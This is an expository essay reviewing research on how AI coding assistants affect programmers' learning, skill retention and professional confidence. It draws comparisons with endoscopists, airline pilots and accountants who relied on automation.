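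The developer has twice made an attempt, hit an error, diagnosed it and corrected it. Each attempt rested on a belief, such as "the form is at fault", which the error contradicted. They then had to find out why they were wrong and try a better explanation. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes the same kind of learning before coding agents, when developers searched for answers, read explanations, weighed alternatives and wrote a fix they could justify. They did this to solve the problem, and learned along the way.

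Delegation can remove all or part of the loop of attempting a solution, meeting an error, diagnosing it and correcting it. A developer who asks for a finished fix skips all four steps. One who writes their own code and pastes each error message into the chat makes attempts and meets errors, but leaves the diagnosis and correction to the assistant. One who asks how databases store times, then writes the fix unaided, still does all four steps and may do them faster.

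Some of the effort in the loop is wasted, such as hunting through a badly organised manual. Cognitive load theory separates wasted effort from the effort that builds understanding. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, point out that people learn more when an aid reduces the wasted effort and preserves the rest. An assistant could therefore help or harm learning, and only experiments can show which it does.

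### The Trio experiment

The best-known experiment is a randomized trial with 52 programmers, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. All the participants used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something such as a server's reply. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, although 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years.

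Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In one, they wrote a timer that printed a message every second while other functions ran. In the other, they fetched records and dealt with any that were missing. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had GPT-4o, a chat assistant that could read their code and write complete solutions. The researchers told participants that a quiz would follow, but asked them to work as fast as they could.

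Neither group could use AI on the quiz, which had 14 questions on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738). If using AI had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred (p = 0.01).

This result is a gap of 17 percentage points, though people often quote it as "17%". The AI group's score was about a quarter lower than that of the group without AI. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15.4 percentage points, so the two figures do not quite match.

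The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some people lost time writing long or frequent questions, several of them up to 11 minutes. Still, everyone with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. The median participant without AI met three errors, compared with one for the median participant with AI. People without AI also met more errors caused by misunderstanding Trio, such as forgetting to wait for an asynchronous function to finish. Shen and Tamkin think that resolving these errors unaided taught participants to debug. This is plausible, but the researchers had not planned to compare question types, and no one has yet tested the explanation by varying how many errors people meet.

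A pilot with 20 people had produced an even larger gap in quiz scores. In two earlier pilots, a quarter to a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers had to move to another recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings to see how people in the AI group had used the assistant. They identified six patterns:

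| Pattern | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation: had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance: began with a question or two, then delegated | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Iterative debugging: repeatedly had the assistant fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Generation, then comprehension: got the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
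| Code with explanation: asked for both together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Conceptual inquiry: asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The groups include 24 of the 26 people, and one person's recording was unavailable. The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 33%, while the 12 in the other groups averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people who had no AI.

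The participants chose how to use the assistant, so these figures can't show whether programmers who ask it for explanations learn just as much as they would without it. Those who asked only about concepts may have been stronger programmers who would have scored well anyway, and those who kept asking for fixes may have been struggling from the start. The groups are also tiny, and the highest average comes from two people. Anthropic says that the analysis does not establish a causal link between the patterns and the scores. To do that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different ways of using the assistant.

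Spending time on a task and running into errors may not be enough to teach a programmer. In *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, the blogger jenniferplusplus points out that the debugging group spent the longest on the tasks and went back and forth over errors, yet scored lowest. One explanation is that its members left the diagnosis to the assistant. Similarly, Shen and Tamkin found that nine people who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but did not score noticeably better.

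### Objections to the trial

jenniferplusplus argues that the trial compared good tools with bad ones as much as AI with no AI. Participants worked in a browser-based editor made for job interviews, which apparently lacked the code completion that programmers normally have. People with AI could get help with syntax from the assistant, while the others had to manage without. In the pilot with 20 people, several of those without AI got stuck on ordinary Python, and the researchers added hints to the instructions before the main trial.

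This is a good reason to doubt the speed comparison, but it does not easily explain the quiz scores. People who lose time to poor tools have less time to learn Trio, so the handicap should have lowered the scores of the group without AI, yet that group scored higher. The time pressure is a more serious problem. People who want to learn a library for their job might ask more questions than people working against the clock for a flat fee of $150.

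In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke accepts that people who hand over a whole task learn less from it, but he disputes the finding on speed. He calculates that AI users were 25% faster when those who retyped the assistant's code are excluded. He also questions the use of GPT-4o, which was already dated. A better model would probably have saved more time, but it is less clear that people would have learned more, since GPT-4o could already write complete solutions to both tasks.

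Shen and Tamkin list several limits of their study. The tasks covered one library and lasted about an hour, whereas programmers build skill over months or years. They did not compare AI with help from a person, and a colleague who handed over the answer might have done as much harm. They gave the quiz right after the tasks, so the study does not show whether the gap would last. They also used a chat assistant, and they expect a greater loss with an agent because the programmer does even less of the work.

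### Better code, poorer recall

Bergh and Vassar tested whether the gap lasts, at least for two days. They gave first-year students at the University of New South Wales in Australia three short tasks in the language C, with a limit of 30 minutes. Some students had ChatGPT and the others had Google with its AI features turned off. The students then answered ten questions from memory, some about general programming concepts and some about the code they had just submitted. They answered the same questions again 48 hours later. The results cover 55 students:

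| | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Average time on the tasks | 16.4 min | 24.1 min |

Both groups forgot very little over the two days, so the gap arose because the ChatGPT group had learned less during the session. When asked after two days to write down any line of their own code, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall one even partly, compared with 4% of the Google group.

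A student who forgets a line of code may still have learned how to solve the problem. The recall score mixes memory for such details with general knowledge, and the students did not attempt a new task without help. The study is therefore better evidence of what students remember about their work than of how well they can program.

The ChatGPT group also spent a third less time on the tasks, which might be the whole reason they remembered less. Bergh and Vassar did not adjust for this, because an assistant affects learning partly by saving time. But a programmer can spend the saved time on more tasks. Goedecke argues, about work in general, that someone who learns only 75% as much from each task could still learn more overall by doing more of them.

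The Australian results don't settle whether this happens. In the time the Google group took, the ChatGPT group could have done about 1.47 times as many tasks. If each task taught them 41/53 as much as it taught the Google group, they would have learned about 14% more in total. But this assumes that the students knew none of the quiz answers before the session. If they could already have answered a quarter of the quiz, the tasks raised the Google group's score by 28 percentage points and the ChatGPT group's by 16, and the ChatGPT group would have learned about 16% less in total even after doing the extra tasks. The students didn't take the quiz beforehand, so either could be true.

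Of the 29 students in the ChatGPT group, 15 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the answer, while 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. The paper does not compare what these two sets of students remembered. Another student, whom the researchers left out of the results, asked ChatGPT for hints instead of solutions. The conversation repeated itself without progress, and the student ran out of time on the second task.

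### When an agent writes the code

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a web game based on tic-tac-toe. Half had a coding agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew they would later be asked questions about the code.

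The students with the agent finished sooner and built more accurate games, but understood their code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. All the students then added new features to their games with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did only slightly better, despite starting from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how well the first version worked, the former agent users did worse than the other students.

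The agent also hid differences in skill. Among students who used the chatbot, those who knew more about web programming built better games. Among those who used the agent, prior knowledge made no clear difference to the game, but it still predicted how well the student understood the code. A teacher or manager who saw only the agent group's finished games could not have told which students understood their code.

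Reviewing the agent's work more carefully may have helped. The seven students who accepted its changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through by sending the next request. But the careful reviewers also knew more beforehand, and they still scored below the average for students who used the chatbot.

This experiment compared two kinds of AI, so it does not show how either group would have done without AI. It also measured whether students understood one program, not whether they acquired a skill they could use elsewhere. Understanding and skill are related, however, since a student who cannot explain how their program determines the winner is unlikely to have learned how to write that part.

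The students knew they understood less with the agent but preferred it anyway. One asked "What's the point of learning all this" if the AI can build it. That is a reasonable question for some work. A programmer who needs Trio once, for a script that a quick test can check, loses little by never learning it. Goedecke adds that companies pay engineers to deliver working software, not to learn. The loss matters more when the programmer will have to extend the code or judge later changes that no simple test can check, because they will then need debugging, the skill that suffered most in the Trio experiment.

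### Trials in which AI helped people learn

Some students learn more with AI, even when they can use it however they like. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test they took without AI immediately afterwards. A week later, they were 3.9 points ahead.

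Two things may explain why these students gained when the programmers lost. Most used AI as a tutor. Of those who used it, 61% only collaborated with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and 9% only had it do the work for them. They also spent as long on the assignment as the students without AI, but shifted some time from writing to reading and searching. In the Australian experiment, the students with ChatGPT finished sooner.

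A much larger study suggests that time matters outside the laboratory too. Zhang (2026), in *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*, reports on a study of 26,000 Chinese students in which AI users scored 20% lower on exams than non-users. Contractor and Reyes, describing what appears to be the same study, say the gap came mainly from AI users who finished their homework fastest. Those who took as long as other students scored just as well. The fastest finishers may have differed in other ways, such as caring less about the subject.

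The evidence from programming is less encouraging than the essay experiment, though some trials found no harm. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (Kazemitabaar, 2023) describes an early one, in which 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 were given 45 Python exercises. Half could use Codex to write code. They did much better on the exercises than the others, and no worse when they had to modify code by hand. A week later they did slightly better on a test without AI, but the difference was not significant. The design may have protected their learning, because every exercise in writing code came with another in changing it, so beginners who had accepted code from Codex soon had to work out how to alter it.

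*AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) reports two laboratory experiments in which access to a chatbot had no significant overall effect on how much students learned. The effect depended on how they used it. Students who let the chatbot do their practice exercises covered more topics but understood them less well, while those who used it as a tutor understood them better. Contractor and Reyes note that the students were learning Python, and that a fault in one experiment restricted copying and pasting. That restriction may have kept some students from giving their exercises to the chatbot.

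AI can also explain code without writing the student's answers. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) tested step-by-step accounts of what a program does as it runs. These accounts improved beginners' immediate performance at TU Delft in the Netherlands, mainly in a lesson on loops, but made no overall difference at the University of Toronto.

### Whether instruction makes the difference

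The patterns in the Trio experiment would be stronger evidence if researchers had told people how to use the assistant. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, mostly outside programming, that did something close to this. Researchers gave everyone the same AI but steered some learners towards using it for help with their own work, for example by making it withhold answers or by requiring learners to take notes. In four of the six, this steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, learners gained no more from a tutor with added guidance than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led learners to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results.

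One of the four successes came from a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that an ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. Students whose version gave hints written by teachers scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on the exam than those with the ordinary tutor. This result does not show that such steering helps students learn more than they would without AI.

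*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also cautions that such trials randomise the tool or the instructions, not how learners think. Learners probably do better because they think more for themselves, but they may also spend longer on the problems or receive clearer explanations.

Teachers can also build AI into a whole course. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Students mostly took the exams in person with pen and paper. The courses were not specifically about programming, but the result makes it hard to blame poor learning on AI itself, because scores rose when instructors decided what students would use it for.

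Programmers at work seldom have an instructor, so they have to judge alone when to ask the assistant for an explanation and when to ask for the code. Beginners may be least able to do this. In *AI Meets the Classroom*, chatbots helped students who already knew more about the subject and harmed those who knew less. Kazemitabaar likewise found that children who had scored higher on a programming test before using Codex showed the most benefit from it a week later.

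However, general programming experience may not be enough. In the Trio experiment, people who had coded for seven or more years but were new to the library also scored lower with AI than without it.

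## Whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have

The participants in Shen and Tamkin's trial had never learned Trio before, so the trial is evidence about skill formation rather than skill decay.

People often confuse losing a skill with never having learned it. *Agents That Teach* cites the trial as evidence that AI is eroding developers' abilities. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) has a summary line stating that AI tools degrade the abilities of software engineers, but the study of engineers it describes is the same trial. A veteran who can no longer find a bug that would once have taken ten minutes is in a different position from someone who never learned how, and may get the skill back with a little practice.

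### What a convincing test would need

To detect skill decay, researchers would test programmers without an assistant, let them work with one for months, and then test them again without it. They would also need a comparison group, ideally chosen at random, that kept working without AI. Suppose the AI group's average score on a debugging test falls from 80 to 70 over a year, while the comparison group's falls from 80 to 76 because the second test was harder. The effect of AI is then (70 − 80) − (76 − 80) = −6, a loss of six points rather than ten.

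A comparison group can also reveal harm that a before-and-after test would miss. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with or without access to AI, then alone again. Their scores rose by 1.95 points without AI, by 1.66 with AI that was costly to use and by 1.32 with AI that was cheap. All three groups improved with practice, so only the comparison suggests that cheap AI held people back, and the evidence is weak (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test). The experiment had the right design, but the participants were still learning the puzzles, so it did not test whether people lose skills they already have.

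As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured experienced programmers' unaided performance before and after a long period of AI use. Such a study would be hard to run because probably few developers would agree to work without AI for a year. Many in METR's second trial were unwilling to give it up even for some of their tasks. The best evidence comes from other professions.

### Endoscopists who used AI on some days

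In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for marking suspected growths on the screen. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres used the tool only on some days, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after.

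Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

All 19 doctors got the tool, so there was no comparison group, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. One expert in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* suggests that the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The study also has no data on how long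 they spent withdrawing the camera. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that this could make a large difference to what they found. The detection rate fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, so part of the fall could be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

The results from the days with AI give another reason for doubt. On those days the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations, less often than when they worked alone before the tool arrived, although the difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower the rate both with and without AI. Skill decay could do so only if the tool failed to make up for the lost skill.

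Another common criticism, reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), is that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. This criticism is weaker. The number did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main measure, but it varies more from patient to patient, so the same change is harder to distinguish from chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but these are so rare that a study of this size could easily have missed a fall of a fifth.

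*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the ideal test. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
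|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from about 23% (a fall) to about 31% (a rise), so it only just excludes a drop as large as the Polish one. This trial had no comparison group either. AI had also not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have depended on it.

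The two results are compatible, because when the researchers measured unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have been looking less carefully rather than losing the ability to see adenomas. Three months does seem a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 27 years. A developer who is used to an agent catching mistakes might likewise read code less carefully on a day without one, and recover within a week.

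### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Some abilities may fade much more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and recorded the pilots' errors.

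The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand. They were a little rusty but made few serious errors, although only two ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the display that shows which way to steer turned off. They had much more trouble when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. Without the navigation computer, 15 of the 16 could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the heading printed on their chart.

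The pilots were also better at noticing faults than at dealing with them. When one altimeter began to give false readings, all 16 said something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked the other, working altimeter, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, so they could not measure how much anyone had declined. The pilots remembered thorough early training, but some may never have been good at diagnosing faults. In an older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots until they were proficient, then measured their skills before and after four months without flying. Their handling of the controls held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight got significantly worse. But those pilots had stopped flying altogether, which is a more drastic change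 than supervising a computer.

The closest equivalents in programming are following what a program is doing and tracing an unexpected result to its cause. If programmers resemble pilots, these skills will fade sooner than routine ones, even in people who had mastered them. Supervising the automation might slow the loss if the person follows it closely. The pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). With only 16 pilots, this is a rough estimate, and poor navigators may be more easily distracted.

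### Accountants who lost their software

In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) found at a Finnish IT company that the effects of automation can stay hidden until it is removed. For more than a decade, the company's accountants had used a program that calculated how much value the company's equipment lost over time and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that left most of this work to the accountants.

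The accountants did not know everything the old program had done. It had been allocating certain differences between the company's accounts and its tax returns, and nobody had asked for this function in the new system because the accountants did not realise it was necessary. They discovered the gap when the balance sheet figures did not match.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, only three of whom had used both systems. Two of those three were accountants. One had done the work by hand before the program arrived and had lost the skill, while the other had started with the program and never learned to do the work by hand. The researchers relied on what people remembered and never tested their skills. The case is often described as one of forgetting, and Lenharo reports that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, but the interviews show this for only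 one of the two.

The accountants recovered their skills by studying the regulations, working backwards from the old program's reports, writing manuals together, taking courses and paying the program's supplier for help with the hardest cases. Their manager disliked the change but thought it had made the team more competent. People may therefore be able to recover a lost skill if they have time, colleagues and old examples to learn from, but a software team might need the skill during an outage, before it has had time to relearn it.

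### What programmers report

There is good evidence that programmers who use AI practise some skills less, but not that they have lost ability. Engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that when they worked with AI, they broke problems into parts, used a debugger (a tool for pausing a program and inspecting it) and read documentation less often. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, most engineers felt they were spending less time on development tasks, especially writing code. Less practice could weaken skills, but these findings alone cannot show whether anyone has become worse at the work.

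Most accounts of actual skill loss are personal. The best known is Malouf's essay *Stack Underflow* (2026), in the magazine *The New Atlantis*. Malouf, an engineer at a large technology company who has been coding for over a decade, took a coding test partly to see whether the skill was still there. The problem was simple, and Malouf could have taught someone else the solution, but got stuck writing it and gave up. "Suddenly I can't build a tree in Java," Malouf writes. A tree is a common way of organising data, and Java is a widely used programming language.

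Malouf had no earlier score to compare with this one. Even before AI, engineers often had to revise for such tests because everyday work seldom involves the same kind of problems, and an hour of practice might have brought the skill back. Malouf also believes that a high-level understanding of software design has survived. The test did not examine this, and the pilots' results are a reason to be less sure of it. Someone who can describe a solution may still be unable to work out why a large system has failed.

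Other programmers describe skill loss as widespread. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), which analyses developers' online discussions, quotes one who accuses colleagues of handing their jobs to AI while they "slowly let their brains rot away". People who join discussions about bad AI-generated code are probably more worried than most programmers.

Self-reports could understate or overstate skill loss. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals may not notice their own skills fading, or may play it down to make a good impression. But a programmer who is used to agents may mistake ordinary slowness for decline.

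METR's two trials may hold the most useful existing data, because ten developers took part in both and did some tasks without AI each time. Researchers could compare the developers' unaided work across the trials, but the comparison would be weak because the tasks differed and developers withheld some of them.

### Whether the old skills still matter

Losing a skill does harm only if someone still needs it. Programmers once wrote in assembly language, which spells out a processor's instructions one by one. Compilers now produce those instructions, and most programmers cannot write assembly and do not need to. Programmers may now be losing the need to write and debug code by hand as well.

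Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills instead of eroding them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation", meaning that when a tool does part of a job reliably, people practise that part less and attend to something else. They consider this safe as long as institutions preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading.

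*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* describes a similar trade among engineers, who are getting better at designing software and directing agents instead of learning new technologies. It also suggests that even reading code is becoming less relevant, but people can stop doing something that is still useful. None of Casner and colleagues' pilots practised navigating by beacon alone, although they would have needed to if the navigation computer had failed.

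A compiler is deterministic, meaning that the same code and settings always give the same result, while an assistant may answer the same request differently each time. Programmers often raise this difference as an objection, but it matters less than it seems. A compiler with a bug would make the same mistake every time, and an assistant that always gave the same wrong answer would be no more trustworthy.

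A more important difference is that a compiler starts from code whose meaning is fixed by the rules of the language, and only has to preserve that meaning. A request in English leaves much of the meaning open. If the booking developer asks an assistant to "store appointments in the clinic's time", somebody has to decide what happens to the appointments already in the database. Assistants are also far less reliable than compilers on realistic work, as their FrontierCode scores show. The comparison with compilers is much fairer when a team has specified exactly what it wants and can test for it automatically.

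Someone still has to judge whether an assistant's work is acceptable, even if the assistant is very good. A developer can probably review a program well without being able to write a tree in Java from memory, so the skill Malouf lost may indeed be obsolete. Reviewers have more need of debugging and code-reading skills. In the experiment with hidden defects, people who rated their own skill higher fixed more of the silent defects, even though an agent had written the code. However, other AI systems can also review code, and a programmer who is much less accurate than they are may add little.

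How much harm a fading skill does depends on how often the assistant fails. Suppose it fails 20 times a year in ways it cannot repair, and each failure takes two hours to fix for a developer who is in practice and ten for one who is not. Staying in practice saves 160 hours a year, which easily justifies working without AI for an hour a week, or about 50 hours a year. If a better assistant fails only twice a year, staying in practice saves 16 hours but still takes about 50. It might be worthwhile even then if those failures stop a clinic from booking patients, because eight more hours of disruption would do far more harm than the loss of the developer's time.

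The remaining failures may also differ from the earlier ones. Some will be problems too difficult for even a developer in full practice to solve. Others will happen because the assistant lacked local knowledge, and a developer who has that knowledge and can still trace a fault through the code could be very useful.

The accountants' experience supports both sides, because their missing knowledge did no apparent harm for more than ten years and became a problem only when the company withdrew the program. Programmers are less likely to lose access to AI altogether, since several companies sell capable assistants. But Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that losing expertise is a problem when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand, even though they have to let obsolete skills go. Accountants can be legally responsible for the tax reports they prepare,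 whether or not they know how the software produced them. Many developers are in a similar but milder position when they approve an agent's change and have to answer for it if the site goes down.

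## What dependence does to confidence and professional identity

Programmers can lose confidence without losing skill. A developer who keeps approving changes they don't understand may start to feel like a fraud, even if they could have written them alone with more time. The Victoria students whom Cassee and colleagues studied give the fullest account of this experience.

The students were taking a third-year course in software architecture, the overall design of a system. Teams of four or five spent a semester designing and building a web application. The teaching staff encouraged them to use AI, expecting it to take over routine coding and leave more time for design. At the start, almost all of the 43 students said they were confident programmers, but 20 had no web development experience. The researchers surveyed them three times and held group discussions with eight of the 16 teams after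 the project.

### How reliance fed on itself

The trouble began with unfamiliar technology and short deadlines. The students had to use TypeScript, a programming language, and Docker, a tool for packaging and running software. They had two weeks to design the first version and two more to build it. One student who already knew TypeScript and Docker said AI was "the only glue" that let the class make progress.

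Students then let AI make decisions for them, sometimes without noticing. In the discussions they repeatedly denied letting it decide the architecture, but one had asked it which files the server side needed and what to put in them, and those choices determine much of a system's architecture.

Some students soon had code they could not judge. When the moderator asked what they did with answers they could not check, one student said they would try to keep going, and another said, "Cross your fingers". Four others nodded. When the code failed, they asked AI for a fix, got a different error and could not tell whether they were closer to finishing. One student who doubted an answer asked a second model, which gave a similar one. Switching models sometimes fixed the code, but the student still did not understand the fault and so needed AI again for the next one.

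Much of this deference was probably justified. A team that had never used Docker was right to think AI knew more about it, and every team delivered a system. But one team later learned enough in three hours to judge the code for its main framework, so at least some of the students could have checked more than they did.

### Shame and detachment

One student felt "shame I have to rely on it rather than my own knowledge". Others were frustrated by answers that sounded certain but turned out to be wrong. One called the AI an "intelligent gaslighter", meaning it made them doubt what they knew. Even the student who refused to change the server code kept reconsidering that decision.

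Several students stopped caring about the project. One felt no pride in the work, and another said it "doesn't feel like my work". A third described the code as one fix on top of another, because the AI kept working around old problems and nobody repaired them. Cassee and colleagues think this detachment kept the cycle going, since a student who sees no point in a project has little reason to learn how it works.

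At the end of each discussion, the students chose a word or metaphor for the role AI had played, and 31 shared theirs. Some chose "mentor", "subject expert" or "god". Three described a junior developer, but one of them said this junior knows everything. Many of the other metaphors were positive, so relying on something more knowledgeable did not make every student unhappy.

### How some students recovered

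Partway through the course, the staff eased the deadlines and gave a lecture and a lab on working with AI. One student said the lighter workload left time to research things instead of asking AI to do them. Another used AI less in the second half because they felt slightly more confident in TypeScript.

The clearest recovery was by a team that had accepted whatever the AI produced until the project "failed spectacularly" just before the first deadline. All its members then spent three hours watching tutorials on NestJS, their server framework. They concluded that AI could not handle NestJS without more guidance. They had not known enough to see this before.

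Students who recovered their judgement did not always use less AI. One still relied on it heavily under pressure from the second deadline, but had learned to direct it and felt more in control. Another became better at using AI and wanted to write more of the code by hand.

### What one course can show

Cassee and colleagues used reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers read what people said and build an interpretation of it. One researcher coded the transcripts and discussed them with the others. The method allows for the possibility that another researcher might interpret the same words differently. It is well suited to finding out what an experience is like and how its parts might connect. It also picked up the shame and detachment that students described only in their own words. On the surveys' multiple-choice questions, almost all of them ticked answers saying that AI had saved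 time or helped their team.

The study cannot show how common the cycle is, because the researchers did not count the students who went through it, and several students described both giving up their judgement and using it. The students also spoke from memory in front of teammates, and the researchers left out teams with serious conflicts.

The study also cannot show that AI caused the detachment, because every team could use AI and some students found the project itself pointless. Large, open-ended projects often overwhelm novices even without AI. The recovery also has several possible causes, because the deadlines eased, the teaching improved and the students gained experience at about the same time. The researchers measured the students' confidence in their own programming only at the start, so the study does not establish that it fell.

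Cassee and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 299 science and engineering students by Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues. Students who trusted AI and used it routinely reported thinking less deeply about their work, but it may be that students who think less deeply use AI more. Cassee and colleagues also mention Brett Codes, a programmer with 19 years of experience who gave up coding agents because they made him care much less about the software. His employer had required him to use them, which may be part of the reason. His video about it went viral, so it evidently resonated with viewers, but it is one person's account.

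### Programs as theories

The Victoria students were stuck partly because nobody on the team understood the code. Storey, who co-wrote the study, described this problem in a February 2026 blog post as *cognitive debt*, a team's loss of shared understanding of its own software. The name comes from technical debt, the shortcuts that make code harder to change later. A team can have cognitive debt even if its code is tidy.

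Storey draws on Peter Naur, a computer scientist who argued in the 1980s that a program includes both its source code and a theory in its developers' minds of what the program does, how it carries out their intentions and how they can change it. On the clinic's booking site, the code might convert each appointment time before storing it. The theory would include why it does so, how receptionists enter phone appointments, and what would go wrong if someone removed the conversion. Different people usually hold different parts of the theory.

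Storey describes a student team who, after about two months, could not make even small changes to their product without causing faults elsewhere. The team blamed messy code, but no one could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together. Storey does not say how much of the code AI had written, and teams lost track of their own software long before AI could write code.

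Developers who lose their understanding of the code find it harder to stop deferring to the assistant, because catching up takes longer as the code grows. Suppose that in the second week of a project, a developer could learn the code in five hours and would then save half an hour on each of the 20 remaining problems. Learning it would save ten hours, so it is worth doing. By the eighth week, the code has grown and would take 15 hours to learn, and only ten problems remain. Learning it would now save only five hours, so the developer is better off asking the assistant again, although they would have done better to learn the code earlier.

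A developer who always defers to the assistant becomes a poorer judge of its answers, which makes the habit easier to justify. They also have less to tell the assistant about what the software is for.

In a follow-up post, Storey lists a loss of confidence when making changes among the effects of cognitive debt. This loss of confidence is specific to one program. A developer who hesitates to change code that nobody understands is right to hesitate, and may be as confident as ever on other projects. But someone who works only on such code could easily conclude that they are a bad programmer.

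Some readers told Storey that teams with good specifications, reviews and documentation would not have this problem. Storey agrees in principle, but argues that AI has made code so easy to produce that even disciplined teams must deliberately slow down to keep understanding it. A stronger objection is that an agent can read the whole program and explain it on request. That could restore much of the lost understanding, and Storey accepts that AI may help. However, an agent cannot recover a reason that nobody recorded, such as a request a receptionist made two years ago.

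### Relief from drudgery and loss of confidence

Handing work to an assistant can be a pleasure, but it left some students feeling empty. Cassee and colleagues use self-determination theory, which the psychologists Ryan and Deci developed, to explain why. The theory holds that people need three things to stay motivated: *autonomy*, the sense that they choose their own actions; *competence*, the sense that they can meet the demands of a situation; and *relatedness*, the sense that they belong among other people.

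The theory helps distinguish two experiences that can look the same from outside. The booking developer might ask an assistant to write forty repetitive tests, or to rewrite server code that the developer cannot follow. In both cases, the assistant does the work and the developer approves it.

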